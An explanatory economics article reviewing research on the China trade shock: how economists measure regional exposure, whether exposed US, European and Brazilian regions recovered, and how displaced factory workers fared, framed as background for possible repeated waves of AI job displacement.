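# Trade Shock Adjustment and Repeated Waves of AI Job Displacement

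## What is a trade shock, and how do economists measure its effects?

A trade shock is a large, fairly sudden change in import competition that reduces demand for some domestic producers and their workers. Economists have most closely studied the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports into rich countries from the 1990s to about 2010, which eliminated roughly one to two million US manufacturing jobs. Researchers have since followed the affected towns and workers for two decades. Their findings bear on what to expect if AI removes jobs in repeated waves, but only to the extent that AI's effects resemble those of import competition. Applying the findings also requires knowing what economists measured, because several of the best-known estimates measure something narrower than they appear to.

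### The China shock

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) dates the start of the China shock to 1992, when the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping extended his market reforms to foreign trade and investment. The shock accelerated after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and leveled off around 2010. China supplied 0.7% of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2.0% in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025).

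Economists can measure the shock because the surge in Chinese imports fell very unevenly across industries. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) reports that by 2007 China accounted for over 40% of US imports of luggage, rubber and plastic footwear, and games and toys, and for over 30% in 28 other industries, including apparel, textiles, furniture and jewelry.

It also helped researchers that few people saw the surge coming. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China Shock*, recall that in 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* expected Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe to be among the leaders in growth over the next 25 years, and China to be among the laggards. China's later growth owed much more to its recovery from the isolation of the Mao years than to anything in American factories, so economists could treat it as something close to a natural experiment.

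Most trade economists around 2000 did not expect a trade shock to do lasting local damage. They thought workers who lost jobs to imports could readily move to other regions, and that any fall in wages would spread thinly across all low-skilled workers. On this view, if a furniture factory closed in North Hickory, North Carolina, its former workers would end up little worse off than service workers with similar skills in Houston or Miami, because both groups effectively competed in one national labor market. Earlier studies had already found that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn less permanently, and that less-educated workers seldom left declining areas. But the trade models of the time treated labor as moving freely between industries and regions, which it mostly did not do during the China shock.

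### How a place gets its exposure number

To see which places the shock affected, researchers divide the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. They then calculate each zone's exposure, or how strongly it stood to be affected given the industries it had before the imports arrived.

The calculation has three ingredients. The first is the share of the zone's workers in each manufacturing industry at the start of the period. Next comes the national growth of Chinese imports in each industry, which researchers divide by that industry's domestic market (what American producers shipped, plus imports, minus exports). The last step multiplies each industry's import growth by its local job share and adds up the results:

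$$\text{Exposure}_i = 100 \times \sum_j \frac{L_{ij}}{L_i} \times \frac{\Delta M_j}{Y_j + M_j - X_j}$$

Here $L_{ij}$ is the number of workers in zone $i$ and industry $j$, $L_i$ is the zone's total number of workers, $\Delta M_j$ is the national rise in imports from China, and $Y_j$, $M_j$ and $X_j$ are the industry's initial shipments, imports and exports.

Millbrook and Harwick are two invented towns, each its own commuting zone with 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them in manufacturing. In this example, Americans initially buy $50 billion of furniture and $400 billion of processed food a year. Over the next ten years, annual imports from China rise by $10 billion in furniture and $4 billion in processed food. Measured against initial spending, import penetration therefore rises by 20 percentage points in furniture and 1 point in processed food.

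| | Millbrook | Harwick |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 1,200 (12%) | 200 (2%) |
| Food-processing workers | 800 (8%) | 1,800 (18%) |
| All other workers | 8,000 (80%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Exposure, in percentage points | 0.12 × 20 + 0.08 × 1 = 2.48 | 0.02 × 20 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.58 |

Millbrook has more than four times Harwick's exposure, though their manufacturing sectors are equally large. A Chinese chair sold in Seattle hurts Millbrook if Millbrook would otherwise have made it, so the calculation does not count the Chinese goods that arrive in Millbrook.

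Tennessee and Alabama both rely heavily on manufacturing, but Tennessee made furniture while Alabama had more heavy industry, which faced little competition from Chinese imports. In their 2013 paper, Autor and colleagues found that the overall size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. They held that size constant in their main estimates to compare factory towns with other factory towns.

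The 2013 paper divided import growth by the industry's national workforce instead of its market, so its exposure measure is in dollars per worker. This is why some estimates are "per $1,000 of imports per worker". Later work mostly uses percentage points, as in the example above.

Neither unit means much by itself, so recent papers restate exposure in standard deviations, a measure of how widely places spread around the average. For 2000–2007, converted to a ten-year pace, Autor and colleagues put average exposure at 1.35 points and the standard deviation at 0.84. The invented Millbrook is therefore about 1.3 standard deviations above the average and Harwick about 0.9 below it. A shock of one standard deviation, or 0.84 points more exposure than the average place, is large but not rare. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers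 and labor markets*, a plain-language essay on the same research, reports that 36% of manufacturing workers faced a shock of at least that size. For each standard deviation, manufacturing jobs fell by 1.4% of a place's initial working-age population by 2019, or about one manufacturing worker in seven. The invented towns are nearly 2.3 standard deviations apart, so by that estimate Millbrook's loss of manufacturing jobs, as a share of its working-age population, would be about 3.2 percentage points larger than Harwick's.

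### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Imports from China can rise because Chinese factories become cheaper and better, or because Americans want more of a product. Only the first cause is the trade shock. If Americans buy more electronics, imports and American electronics jobs may rise together, and a simple comparison of imports and jobs would make imports look less harmful than they are.

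To address this problem, researchers use an instrumental variable, a measure that moves with the cause of interest but, ideally, not with other factors that could distort the comparison. Their instrument is based on the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland). When Chinese sales of a product rise in all of these countries and in the United States at once, the most likely common cause is in China. Researchers recalculate each zone's exposure using the eight countries' growth in imports from China instead of US growth. They also use the zone's industry mix from ten years earlier, in case employers had already begun shrinking in anticipation. They then use only the part of US exposure that the instrument predicts.

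Import growth across 397 detailed industries was highly correlated in the two markets (0.92), so the stand-in predicts well. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2013 that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.60 percentage points when they used the stand-in, compared with 0.17 when they didn't. About a quarter of the gap came from errors in measuring local employment, and they attribute the rest to the demand problem.

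The eight-country comparison could be biased if rich countries had similar booms at the same time, in housing for instance, but dropping steel, flat glass and cement from the data moved the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.57. Automation is harder to rule out. Bertrand (2021), in *Comments and Discussion*, a published response to the persistence paper, points out that the low-skill industries most open to Chinese competition may also have been the ones adopting labor-saving machines, in every rich country at once. The comparison cannot separate the effects of automation from those of Chinese competition.

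The researchers defend their result with other evidence. They control for how much routine work each place had and find almost no correlation between that measure and exposure to China, though the measure would miss machines specific to one industry. They also find that, over the 1970s and 1980s combined, the zones later hit by Chinese imports were not already losing manufacturing jobs faster than others. I find this fairly persuasive about the timing, but less so about how much of the later loss imports alone caused.

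Economists call the general technique a shift-share design because it combines national shifts with local shares. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2025) explain that researchers can justify it by arguing either that the national shifts are unrelated to other changes in the same industries, or that the local shares are unrelated to other changes in the same places. Autor and colleagues (2025) make the first argument.

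### From local comparisons to national totals

The method compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, so it measures relative effects. Suppose imports destroyed 300 jobs in Millbrook and 100 in Harwick, a difference of 200. If cheaper goods also created 100 jobs in each town, the difference would still be 200, but the towns' combined loss would fall from 400 to 200. The method therefore misses any effect that is the same everywhere. It also doesn't separately measure spillovers, such as Harwick gaining orders that Millbrook lost.

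To turn their local estimate into a national total, Autor and colleagues had to assume in 2013 that exposure to Chinese imports reduced the total number of manufacturing jobs rather than only shifting them between places. They thought this plausible because American imports from China had grown far more than American exports to China. They multiplied the local estimate by the national growth in imports per worker, counting only the 48% of that growth they could attribute to Chinese supply. They estimated that 1.53 million manufacturing jobs were lost between 1990 and 2007, 982,000 of them after 2000.

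Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, tried to estimate the national effect on jobs by splitting it into direct losses in industries that compete with imports, losses among their suppliers and customers, gains as workers and capital move elsewhere, and further losses as people with less income spend less. Comparing industries nationally, they estimated direct losses of 560,000 manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011. Including suppliers and customers raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million across the whole economy. A separate estimate from commuting zones, which includes some of the effects of workers and capital moving and of people spending less, was 2.4 million.

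The Washington Center essay gives a higher figure for manufacturing, 1.5 to 2 million jobs lost between 2000 and 2007, but it also attributes about a quarter of the period's decline in manufacturing jobs to the shock. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Manufacturing employment fell from 17.1 million to 13.9 million over those years by the count that Acemoglu and colleagues use, and a quarter of that fall is about 800,000. The 1.5 to 2 million figure is widely quoted, but roughly one million fits the detailed estimates for the 2000s better.

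Bertrand doubts that any of these methods settles how much the trade shock affected national employment. Manufacturing's share of US employment fell in a nearly straight line from the mid-1960s to the early 2010s, and the job losses of the 2000s were concentrated around two recessions, while Chinese imports rose steadily. The exposure measure also leaves out exports to China, which grew about a quarter as much as imports, and the savings American firms made on cheaper Chinese parts. She accepts that the hardest-hit communities may have suffered for a long time. The local comparisons are therefore more reliable than the national totals, and they matter most for understanding how people and places adjust.

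### Places and people

Even a sound local estimate can show a place recovering from a trade shock when its displaced workers have not, because new people may arrive or grow up and take jobs there. Autor and colleagues separate the two outcomes by linking employers' payroll records to individuals in 43 states, which lets them follow the same people from 2000 to 2019. Exposed places eventually regained their job counts, but the workers employed there when the shock began did not, on average, recover.

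Whether a town appears to have recovered can also depend on whether economists look at the number of jobs or the employment rate, which is the share of working-age adults who have jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults, 600 of them employed. Some years later it has 1,200 working-age adults, 660 of them employed. The number of jobs has risen by 10%, but the employment rate has fallen from 60% to 55%.

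### What counts as a repeated wave

Displacement is the loss of jobs that employers no longer need. A wave is a period in which displacement is concentrated in particular tasks, occupations or places. Waves are repeated when one follows another, and they overlap when a new one begins before adjustment to the last is complete. "Repeated" can still mean several things, and the evidence for each comes from different data.

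A worker can be displaced more than once, as when a furniture maker retrains as a bookkeeper and then loses the bookkeeping job too. Measuring this requires records that follow individuals, because a town-level count of 1,000 lost jobs could mean 1,000 people displaced once or 500 people displaced twice.

Trade shocks can hit the same place more than once, even if different residents lose their jobs each time. Among large commuting zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed to the China shock in both the 1990s and the 2000s, while Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least exposed in both decades. But successive shocks do not always hit the same places. The places that faced export surges from Japan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s had limited overlap with those that China hit later, and they had been richer and better educated.

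It can also be unclear whether a wave has ended. Bertrand asks whether the towns hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s faced growing competition from Vietnam and its neighbors in the 2010s, which would partly explain their lasting troubles. Autor and colleagues reply that import competition barely grew. China's share of US manufacturing imports was 23.4% in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, while that of the poorer Southeast Asian countries and Bangladesh rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. These are national shares, so competition could still have grown more in some towns.

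Finally, waves can overlap, so that people displaced by one are still looking for work when the next begins. The Great Recession began while Chinese imports were still rising, and national unemployment stayed above 8% from 2009 to 2012. A furniture worker laid off in 2007 was soon competing for jobs with people laid off in the recession. The zones more exposed to China also tended to be more exposed to the recession, with a correlation of 0.48, so published estimates of the China shock's lasting damage may include some damage from the recession.

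## Did the places hit by import competition recover?

On average, the American commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports regained as many jobs as they had lost, about 12 years after China joined the WTO. Most of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools and shops, not factories. The employment rate in those zones was still depressed in 2019. Results elsewhere vary. In Germany, growth in other industries outweighed factory losses from the start, while exposed regions in Brazil fell further behind for most of two decades.

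### Job counts and employment rates in the United States

Autor and colleagues (2025) estimated how one extra standard deviation of exposure changed a commuting zone's employment in each year from 2001 to 2019, compared with 2000. They express job changes as a share of the zone's working-age population in 2000, so a loss of 1 point means one fewer job for every 100 working-age adults living there that year.

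| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | about −1 |

Factory job losses kept growing after 2010, although Chinese imports had leveled off by then. More than 90% of the losses came from the most exposed third of manufacturing, which includes textiles, clothing, furniture, plastics and electronics. Other industries made up for about 60% of the lost factory jobs in the first decade. Job growth in those industries then sped up. By 2019, relative to less exposed zones, the more exposed zones had gained two and a half times as many jobs outside manufacturing as they had lost in manufacturing.

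A rough calculation from the same figures shows that population growth can account for the lower employment rate. About 75% of working-age adults in the data had jobs in 2000, so a zone with 100,000 working-age adults would have had 75,000 workers. An extra 2,100 jobs would raise employment by 2.8%. But Autor and colleagues estimate that the working-age population of a more exposed zone grew by an extra 5%, or 3% after allowing for earlier population trends. If the population grew by 4%, the zone would have 77,100 workers among 104,000 adults, and its employment rate would be 74.1%, about a percentage point lower than before.

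Factory workers in exposed zones became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, although standard models had predicted that people would eventually leave places where factories closed. Meanwhile, young people and immigrants entered the local workforce. The timing suggests that this wasn't simply because these zones were already growing. The number of 18-to-24-year-olds fell by 1–2% in the first five or six years after China joined the WTO, recovered by 2010, and only then grew faster than in less exposed zones.

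More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, including doctors' offices, pharmacies, nursing homes and schools. Retail came next, mainly grocery stores and supercenters, followed by restaurants and other leisure businesses. This fits the change in population, because exposed zones gained children and people over 65. These industries serve local residents and face little foreign competition, but they generally pay similar workers less than manufacturing does.

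Three of the same economists had reached a bleaker conclusion in their 2021 study of persistence. They measured jobs as a share of each year's population, so population growth alone could not make a place look recovered. By this measure, jobs outside manufacturing had offset almost none of the factory losses by 2019. In a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure, the employment rate had fallen by a little over 1 percentage point more than in a zone at the 25th, and income per person had grown by 1.8 points less. The extra unemployment in exposed zones peaked in 2011 and was close to zero by 2017, but many of the people without jobs had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed.

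Both studies find a lower employment rate, so that result is firmer than their population findings, which disagree. The 2021 study found no clear change in the total working-age population, but declines among 25-to-39-year-olds and the foreign-born. The later study finds overall population growth, partly due to foreign-born workers. Differences in samples and statistical controls may explain the disagreement.

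### Why less educated and more specialized places did worse

Outcomes in individual places varied widely around the average. The 2021 study found more severe damage in zones where fewer residents had college degrees and where employment depended on a few industries.

Education probably mattered because the industries that grew had more use for graduates, who account for nearly all of the net job growth that Autor and colleagues (2025) find in exposed zones. When a specialized town's main industry shrinks, its suppliers lose their customers, and few other employers nearby need the same skills. Autor and colleagues also cite evidence that import competition reduced tax revenue and public services, which could make a place less attractive to new businesses.

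Some older industrial cities recovered by moving into new industries. Boston shifted from manufacturing to health sciences and biomedical research, and Pittsburgh from steel to health care, robotics and software. Both have major universities, but so does Philadelphia, which struggled after its factories declined. Few of the furniture and textile towns that faced Chinese competition had anything comparable to build on.

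### Western Europe, Germany and Canada

In the *Employment Outlook 2026*, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, apply the American method elsewhere. They use payroll records from 14 countries and pool nine of them for their estimate of trade's effect in Western Europe. Because the European Union admitted much of Central and Eastern Europe between 2004 and 2007, they count competition from that region as well as from China. In Western Europe, the eastern enlargement had a somewhat larger effect than competition from China.

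One standard deviation more exposure to import competition reduced manufacturing employment in Western Europe by 0.5% of the initial working-age population by 2018. That was about one manufacturing job in ten, compared with one in seven in the United States. Employment in other sectors rose by 0.7% of that population, with the gains first exceeding the factory losses in 2015. The new jobs were mainly in public services, such as health and education, and in business services, such as finance and information technology. Restaurants and hotels, which added many jobs in exposed American zones, hardly grew.

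A mild shock did not guarantee a quick recovery. Canada lost only about one manufacturing job in 23, but its exposed regions showed no offsetting growth.

Germany did much better, though not because its exposed regions kept their factory jobs. Manufacturing there fell by a full point, twice the Western European average. Other jobs grew by 2.1 points, however, and outweighed the losses from the start. Barreto and colleagues offer several reasons for Germany's advantage:

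- Chinese goods mostly displaced imports from other low-wage countries, so they competed less directly with German products.
- Germany specialized in machinery and equipment, which Chinese firms wanted to buy as they expanded. Once economists count exports, trade with low-wage countries created more German manufacturing jobs than it destroyed.
- A long period of wage restraint may have kept German exporters competitive.

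These reasons explain Germany's national record better than they explain the recovery of its import-exposed regions, because the regional estimates leave out exports. Migration between regions may be more relevant to that recovery. In Germany, it added to the growth of non-manufacturing jobs in exposed places, whereas in the United States and Western Europe as a whole it slowed that growth.

In Japan, regions that specialized in industries with large import growth gained jobs, because manufacturers used cheaper Chinese parts and expanded their exports. The effect of an import surge on a place thus depends partly on whether the imports replace local products or are used to make them.

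### Brazil's widening gap

The China shock went on for years, which makes it hard to tell slow adjustment from continuing damage. Brazil offers a cleaner test because its government cut average tariffs from 30.5% to 12.8% between 1990 and 1995 and then left them roughly stable. Clothing and rubber producers lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming and mining lost little. Regions therefore faced very different shocks depending on their industries.

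The earnings gap between harder-hit and less affected regions grew, although the usual expectation was that it would shrink as workers moved to better labor markets. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017) found in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. In an earlier version, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (2014), they estimated that a region facing a tariff cut 10 points larger than another's, roughly the difference between a hard-hit region and a lightly affected one, had about 3.6% lower formal earnings by 2000. The gap widened for more than a decade and began to level off only in the late 2000s.

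They attribute this to the slow departure of capital and the loss of local clustering. A factory owner who faces new competition may keep using a building and machines that still work but decide not to replace them. As the equipment wears out, the factory needs fewer workers. A smaller workforce then makes the region less attractive to new investment, so the declines in capital and labor reinforce each other. Firms also benefit from being near suppliers, customers and skilled workers, and each closure reduces those benefits for the firms that remain. The number of firms and the rate of job destruction in harder-hit regions changed slowly, as this explanation implies.

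They also looked for later shocks that might have hit the same regions, but controlling for tariff changes after 1995, growth in imports and exports, and Brazil's currency devaluations made little difference to the estimates. The timing of changes in trade did not fit either, because between 1995 and 2003 the estimated effect on earnings grew more than elevenfold while the effect on exports stayed flat and the effect on imports shrank.

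*Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) finds that harder-hit regions of Brazil had more people out of work in 2000, but no detectable difference remained by 2010. By then, people who could not return to formal employment had taken informal jobs, which lack the signed work card that brings legal protections and benefits. The employment rate in these regions had recovered, but their formal employment and earnings were worse relative to other regions than a decade earlier. The United States has a much smaller informal sector, so its displaced workers may be more likely to remain without work.

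### Disputes over the estimates

**Spillovers and the national total.** Local comparisons miss spillovers, which can be losses as well as gains. The invented Harwick, for example, might lose business because Millbrook's residents have less to spend. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023) found in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* that the losses outweighed the gains. Employment and wages grew more slowly in zones near others with heavy import competition. Zones that bought more of the goods that became cheaper did not gain jobs as a result.

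Adão and colleagues estimated that the China shock, including both direct effects and spillovers, eliminated about 3 million American jobs between 1990 and 2007. Earlier models of the whole economy implied losses roughly a tenth as large. The researchers attribute much of the gap to those models' assumptions that firms gained nothing from clustering and that few people stopped working when wages fell.

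The 3 million figure also depends on assumptions. With 722 commuting zones, there are more than 520,000 possible effects of one zone on another, too many to estimate separately, so Adão and colleagues had to assume a structure for how trade links transmit losses. The 2021 study of persistence used a simpler check. It added the exposure of other zones, weighted by their size and distance, and found only small and imprecise spillovers. Bertrand's doubts about national totals still stand, but neither result supports the idea that gains in neighboring places canceled out the local losses.

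**Workplaces that changed industry.** Some of the lost factory jobs may have been reclassified. Using Census Bureau records on individual workplaces, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2024) attributed about 40% of the estimated manufacturing loss to workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity. For example, a shoe company might close its production line but keep the site for design, management and wholesaling. They also found that service jobs replaced manufacturing jobs mostly in places with well-educated workforces, and much less in the factory areas of the Midwest and South, which fits the 2021 results on education.

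This finding is a serious problem for any simple count of lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence that the original workers were fine. If a converted workplace kept its staff, payroll records would show them moving from manufacturing to another industry. Barreto and colleagues estimate that such moves, net of moves in the other direction, made up only 14% of the American manufacturing decline by 2018. Both findings could be true if firms replaced many of their workers as they converted, or if some workers left in later years. Reclassification also cannot explain why the employment rate fell.

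The case for blaming imports depends partly on the claim that exposed places were not already losing factory jobs faster than others before 1990. Economists check this by comparing places with similar characteristics. Arora (2026) points out in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* that those characteristics can themselves reflect earlier gains or losses.

Suppose two zones each had 20% of their workers in manufacturing in 1990, but one had 26% in 1975 and the other 22%. Matching on the 1990 share pairs a zone that has just lost many factory jobs with one that has lost few. Because zones with more manufacturing tended to face more Chinese competition later, this matching makes the exposed places look worse before 1990 than they were, which can hide an upward trend.

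Arora repeated the comparison using characteristics measured in 1975. In all six ten-year windows before 1990, manufacturing employment had done better in zones that would later face more Chinese competition. With the 1990 characteristics, most of these differences shrank by about half or more, and the most recent one disappeared. The estimated effect of imports after 1990 became larger, not smaller: each extra $1,000 of imports per worker went with a fall in manufacturing employment of 0.36 points, compared with 0.27 using the later characteristics. (These estimates relate jobs directly to American imports, without the eight-country comparison, so they are not comparable with the 0.60 reported earlier.)

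If the earlier upward trend had continued, the damage from imports would be greater than the standard estimate, but the trend might have reversed for some other reason, such as automation. Arora calculates that the finding of job losses holds if any such unexplained divergence after 1990 was at most 0.55 times the largest one before. If it could have been as large as the earlier one, the plausible range runs from a loss of 0.99 points to a gain of 0.26. Using the 1990 characteristics raises the threshold only to 0.60, so the result is somewhat fragile either way. This test covers factory jobs up to 2007, not the later recovery.

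### How long adjustment took

Different measures recovered at different times, and some had not recovered when the data ended.

| Place | Main shock | When total jobs recovered, relative to less exposed regions | What had not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China's WTO entry, 2001 | 2013, after 12 years | Employment rate, still about 1 point lower in 2019 |
| Western Europe (nine countries) | China's WTO entry, 2001, and EU enlargement, from 2004 | 2015, after 14 and 11 years | Manufacturing jobs, still lower in 2018 |
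| Germany | Same as Western Europe | No initial net loss | Manufacturing jobs, still lower in 2018 |
| Canada | China's WTO entry, 2001 | Not by 2018, after 17 years | Total jobs |
| Brazil | Tariff cuts, 1990–1995 | Joblessness back to normal by 2010, but formal jobs still lower | Formal earnings, still lower after 20 years |

These are averages, and many places do better. Barreto and colleagues cite a separate OECD study of six countries from 1975 to 2023, in which more than half of the places facing industrial restructuring held up or recovered within a decade. But for an American commuting zone with heavy exposure, 12 years is the best available benchmark for how long the number of jobs takes to recover. The employment rate takes more than 18 years, and the data do not show an end point. A second wave that reached the same place within 12 years would, on average, arrive before even the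 number of jobs had recovered.

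## What happened to the workers themselves?

Nearly two decades after China joined the WTO, factory workers from the American places most exposed to Chinese imports were almost as likely to have a job as factory workers from elsewhere. But their jobs tended to pay less, and they took only a small share of the new work in hospitals, schools and shops. Most of that work went to young people and immigrants who had not held the old jobs.

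### How factory employment fell

A worker whose factory job disappears can find work in another industry, move to another region, or stop working. Autor and colleagues (2025) used payroll records to split the change in a zone's employment into flows of people. The table gives the effect by 2019 of one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000. A positive number means that the flow raised the zone's employment.

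| Source of the change | Manufacturing | Other industries | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people (under 18 in 2000) starting work | −0.75 | +2.43 | +1.68 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 starting work | −0.07 | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Workers changing sector within the zone | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Fewer workers leaving for other zones | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.29 |
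| More workers leaving employment before 65 | −0.04 | −0.38 | −0.42 |
| Workers turning 65 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Total | −1.38 | +3.49 | +2.11 |

More than half of the fall in factory employment came from fewer young people taking factory jobs. Factory workers retire and quit everywhere, but factories in exposed zones hired school-leavers to replace them less often than factories in less exposed zones did. Almost all of the recruits they would otherwise have hired had no college degree. About another fifth of the fall came from fewer workers arriving from other zones.

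In the United States, workers' moves from manufacturing to other industries explain only 14% of the decline in manufacturing and about 6% of the growth in other industries. The pattern is similar in the OECD countries that Barreto and colleagues studied, where net moves out of manufacturing account for less than 15% of its decline. Moves between regions usually account for even less, with Germany the exception.

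In the first few years, factory workers leaving employment accounted for about a third of the fall in manufacturing jobs, but by 2019 they accounted for almost none of it. The larger number for other industries probably reflects immigrants going home, because the records show only that a person no longer has an American job, not whether they left the country.

These flows describe how the number of factory jobs fell, but they don't measure how many people the shock hurt. For example, a laid-off furniture worker who found a worse job at another factory in the same zone does not appear in the table.

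### The factory workers of 2000

To see what became of the original workers, Autor and colleagues also followed everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000 and was still under 65 in each later year. For every 100 of these workers, one standard deviation more exposure had the following effects by 2019:

- 2.5 more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone.
- 1.2 fewer still worked in manufacturing there.
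- 1.6 fewer worked in another zone.
- 0.3 fewer had any job.

Changing sector was therefore the main way people left manufacturing, even though it contributed little to the growth of other industries. Both findings can hold because factory workers made up only about 11% of working-age adults in 2000. By a rough calculation, 2.5% of them is less than 0.3 percentage points of the working-age population, while other industries grew by 3.5 points.

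The shortfall in employment was close to 1 in 100 in 2010 and not statistically distinguishable from zero in 2019. The method makes the recovery look stronger than it was, because it drops people from the count when they turn 65. The 2019 figure therefore excludes everyone who was 46 or older in 2000. By a rough estimate from the age data, that was more than a third of all factory workers. Someone who lost a job at 55 in 2005 and never found another would count as jobless in 2010 but would not be counted in 2019.

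### Who took the new jobs, and what they paid

Generational adjustment is recovery through new entrants to work. In exposed American zones, these entrants came in two groups. Adults with no earlier recorded American job began entering work soon after the shock, and the increase in this group was entirely foreign-born. People who were under 18 in 2000 followed about ten years later and made up the larger group.

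The new workforce differed from the old one. Women took about three-quarters of the net new jobs. Employment of college graduates rose throughout, while employment of people without degrees fell by as much as 1.1 points and did not return to parity until 2019. Among young people born in the United States, entry to work rose by 2.2 points for Hispanic people and people in the mainly Asian "other race" category, and fell by 1.6 points for white and Black people.

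The reason so many young people entered work in these places is less clear. Exposed zones did not have more children when the shock began, so a larger number of children already growing up there does not explain the increase. Autor and colleagues suggest that workers who stayed may have raised children who then looked for jobs locally, but they could not link parents to children to check. The size of young people's contribution to non-factory jobs is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.2 points.

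The new jobs paid less than the old ones. Autor and colleagues divided American workers in 2000 into three equal groups by earnings and kept the same cutoffs, adjusted for inflation, for later years. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs were in the middle and top thirds. Of the net gain in jobs across all industries, 62% was in the bottom third and only 6% in the top. Inexperience or lower skill among the new workers cannot fully explain this, because all of the net growth was in industries that pay less than average for similar workers. College graduates were the exception, since more than half of their extra jobs outside manufacturing were in the top third.

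### Losses by pay and education

The place-based figures understate what an individual could lose because they average over all of a zone's factory workers, including those whose industry faced little competition. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) measured exposure by each worker's own industry in 1991. It used Social Security records from 1992 to 2007 to follow about 500,000 people with steady work histories.

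They compared a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure with a similar one at the 25th. Over the 16 years, the more exposed worker lost earnings relative to the other worth 46% of one year's initial pay, or about 2.9% a year. *Trade and inequality in Europe and the US* (Dorn and Levell, 2024) reports a similar loss for British workers, 3.1% a year between 2000 and 2007, for the same comparison.

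The more exposed Americans worked in almost as many years as the others, so most of their loss came from earning less per year. Some of that drop could still come from months without work, because the records count any year with some earnings as a year of work. The more exposed workers also relied mainly on disability benefits for about half a month longer on average.

For every $100 that workers lost at their original employer and in its broad industry, they made up about $49 by moving to manufacturers in other industries and close to nothing by moving outside manufacturing.

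The averages hide large differences by pay. Dorn and Levell report that in both countries, the same increase in import competition cost workers in the lowest-paid third over 60% more, as a share of their earnings, than workers in the middle third. The best-paid third lost least. The 2025 research on exposed places gives a similar ranking for American factory workers, and it shows what kind of jobs they ended up in:

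| Effect by 2019, per 100 factory workers of 2000 | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Best-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any job | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| With a job in the top third of earnings | −1.6 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

The lowest-paid workers were hurt mostly by missing out on promotions. Many in the middle third also missed out on better pay while staying in manufacturing. About two-thirds of their shortfall in top-third jobs occurred among people who were still in manufacturing in the same zone in 2019, whom a count of layoffs would miss.

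The best-paid workers also lost good factory jobs, but they replaced nearly all of them. For every 100 of these workers, 1.9 fewer held a top-third job in manufacturing in their original zone, and 1.8 more held one in another sector or zone.

Timing seems to have helped high-wage workers. In an earlier version of the Social Security study, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2013) found that import competition caused a lot of job changes among high-wage workers as well as low-wage workers. But high-wage workers lost little in earnings when they changed employers, and they were less likely than low-wage workers to leave their original firm during a mass layoff. Most likely, they left before the layoffs came, while low-wage workers stayed until their jobs ended. That would also explain why earlier research on mass layoffs, which counted only workers who were still there at the end, had found fairly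 similar losses for all kinds of workers. Low-wage workers who did move went mainly to other factories, where imports could hit them again.

Education had a similar effect, although the kind of education mattered. After Denmark's textile import quotas ended in the 2000s, earnings and working hours fell sharply for textile workers with at most a high-school degree but did not change significantly for college graduates. Unemployment rose most among workers with vocational training specific to manufacturing, which was useful only while the industry was hiring.

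### Why so few people moved

Economists estimate the cost of changing industry from how people respond to differences in pay. If pay in one industry rises well above pay in another and few workers switch, something must be holding them back, and economists can use a model to express that obstacle as a sum of money. The sum includes retraining, lost seniority and anything else that makes a move unattractive.

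Dorn and Levell summarize several such models. For Denmark, Ashournia estimated a one-time cost of 10–19% of a year's earnings. Even with that fairly modest cost, it would take nearly a decade for 90% of the moves resulting from a permanent 10% fall in the prices of manufactured goods to happen. Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren (2010) simulated a 30% tariff cut in the United States and found that it would take eight years to complete 95% of the adjustment. Dix-Carneiro (2014) showed that workers move even more slowly when capital is slow to move, because growing industries need buildings and machines before they can hire. Changing occupation can cost as much as changing industry, so a bookkeeper at a furniture factory may find it easier to leave than a furniture maker.

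The estimated costs depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so close comparisons across countries would be a mistake. The adjustment times come from simulations of a single shock in which workers eventually move, but in exposed American zones, young people and immigrants did much of the adjusting instead.

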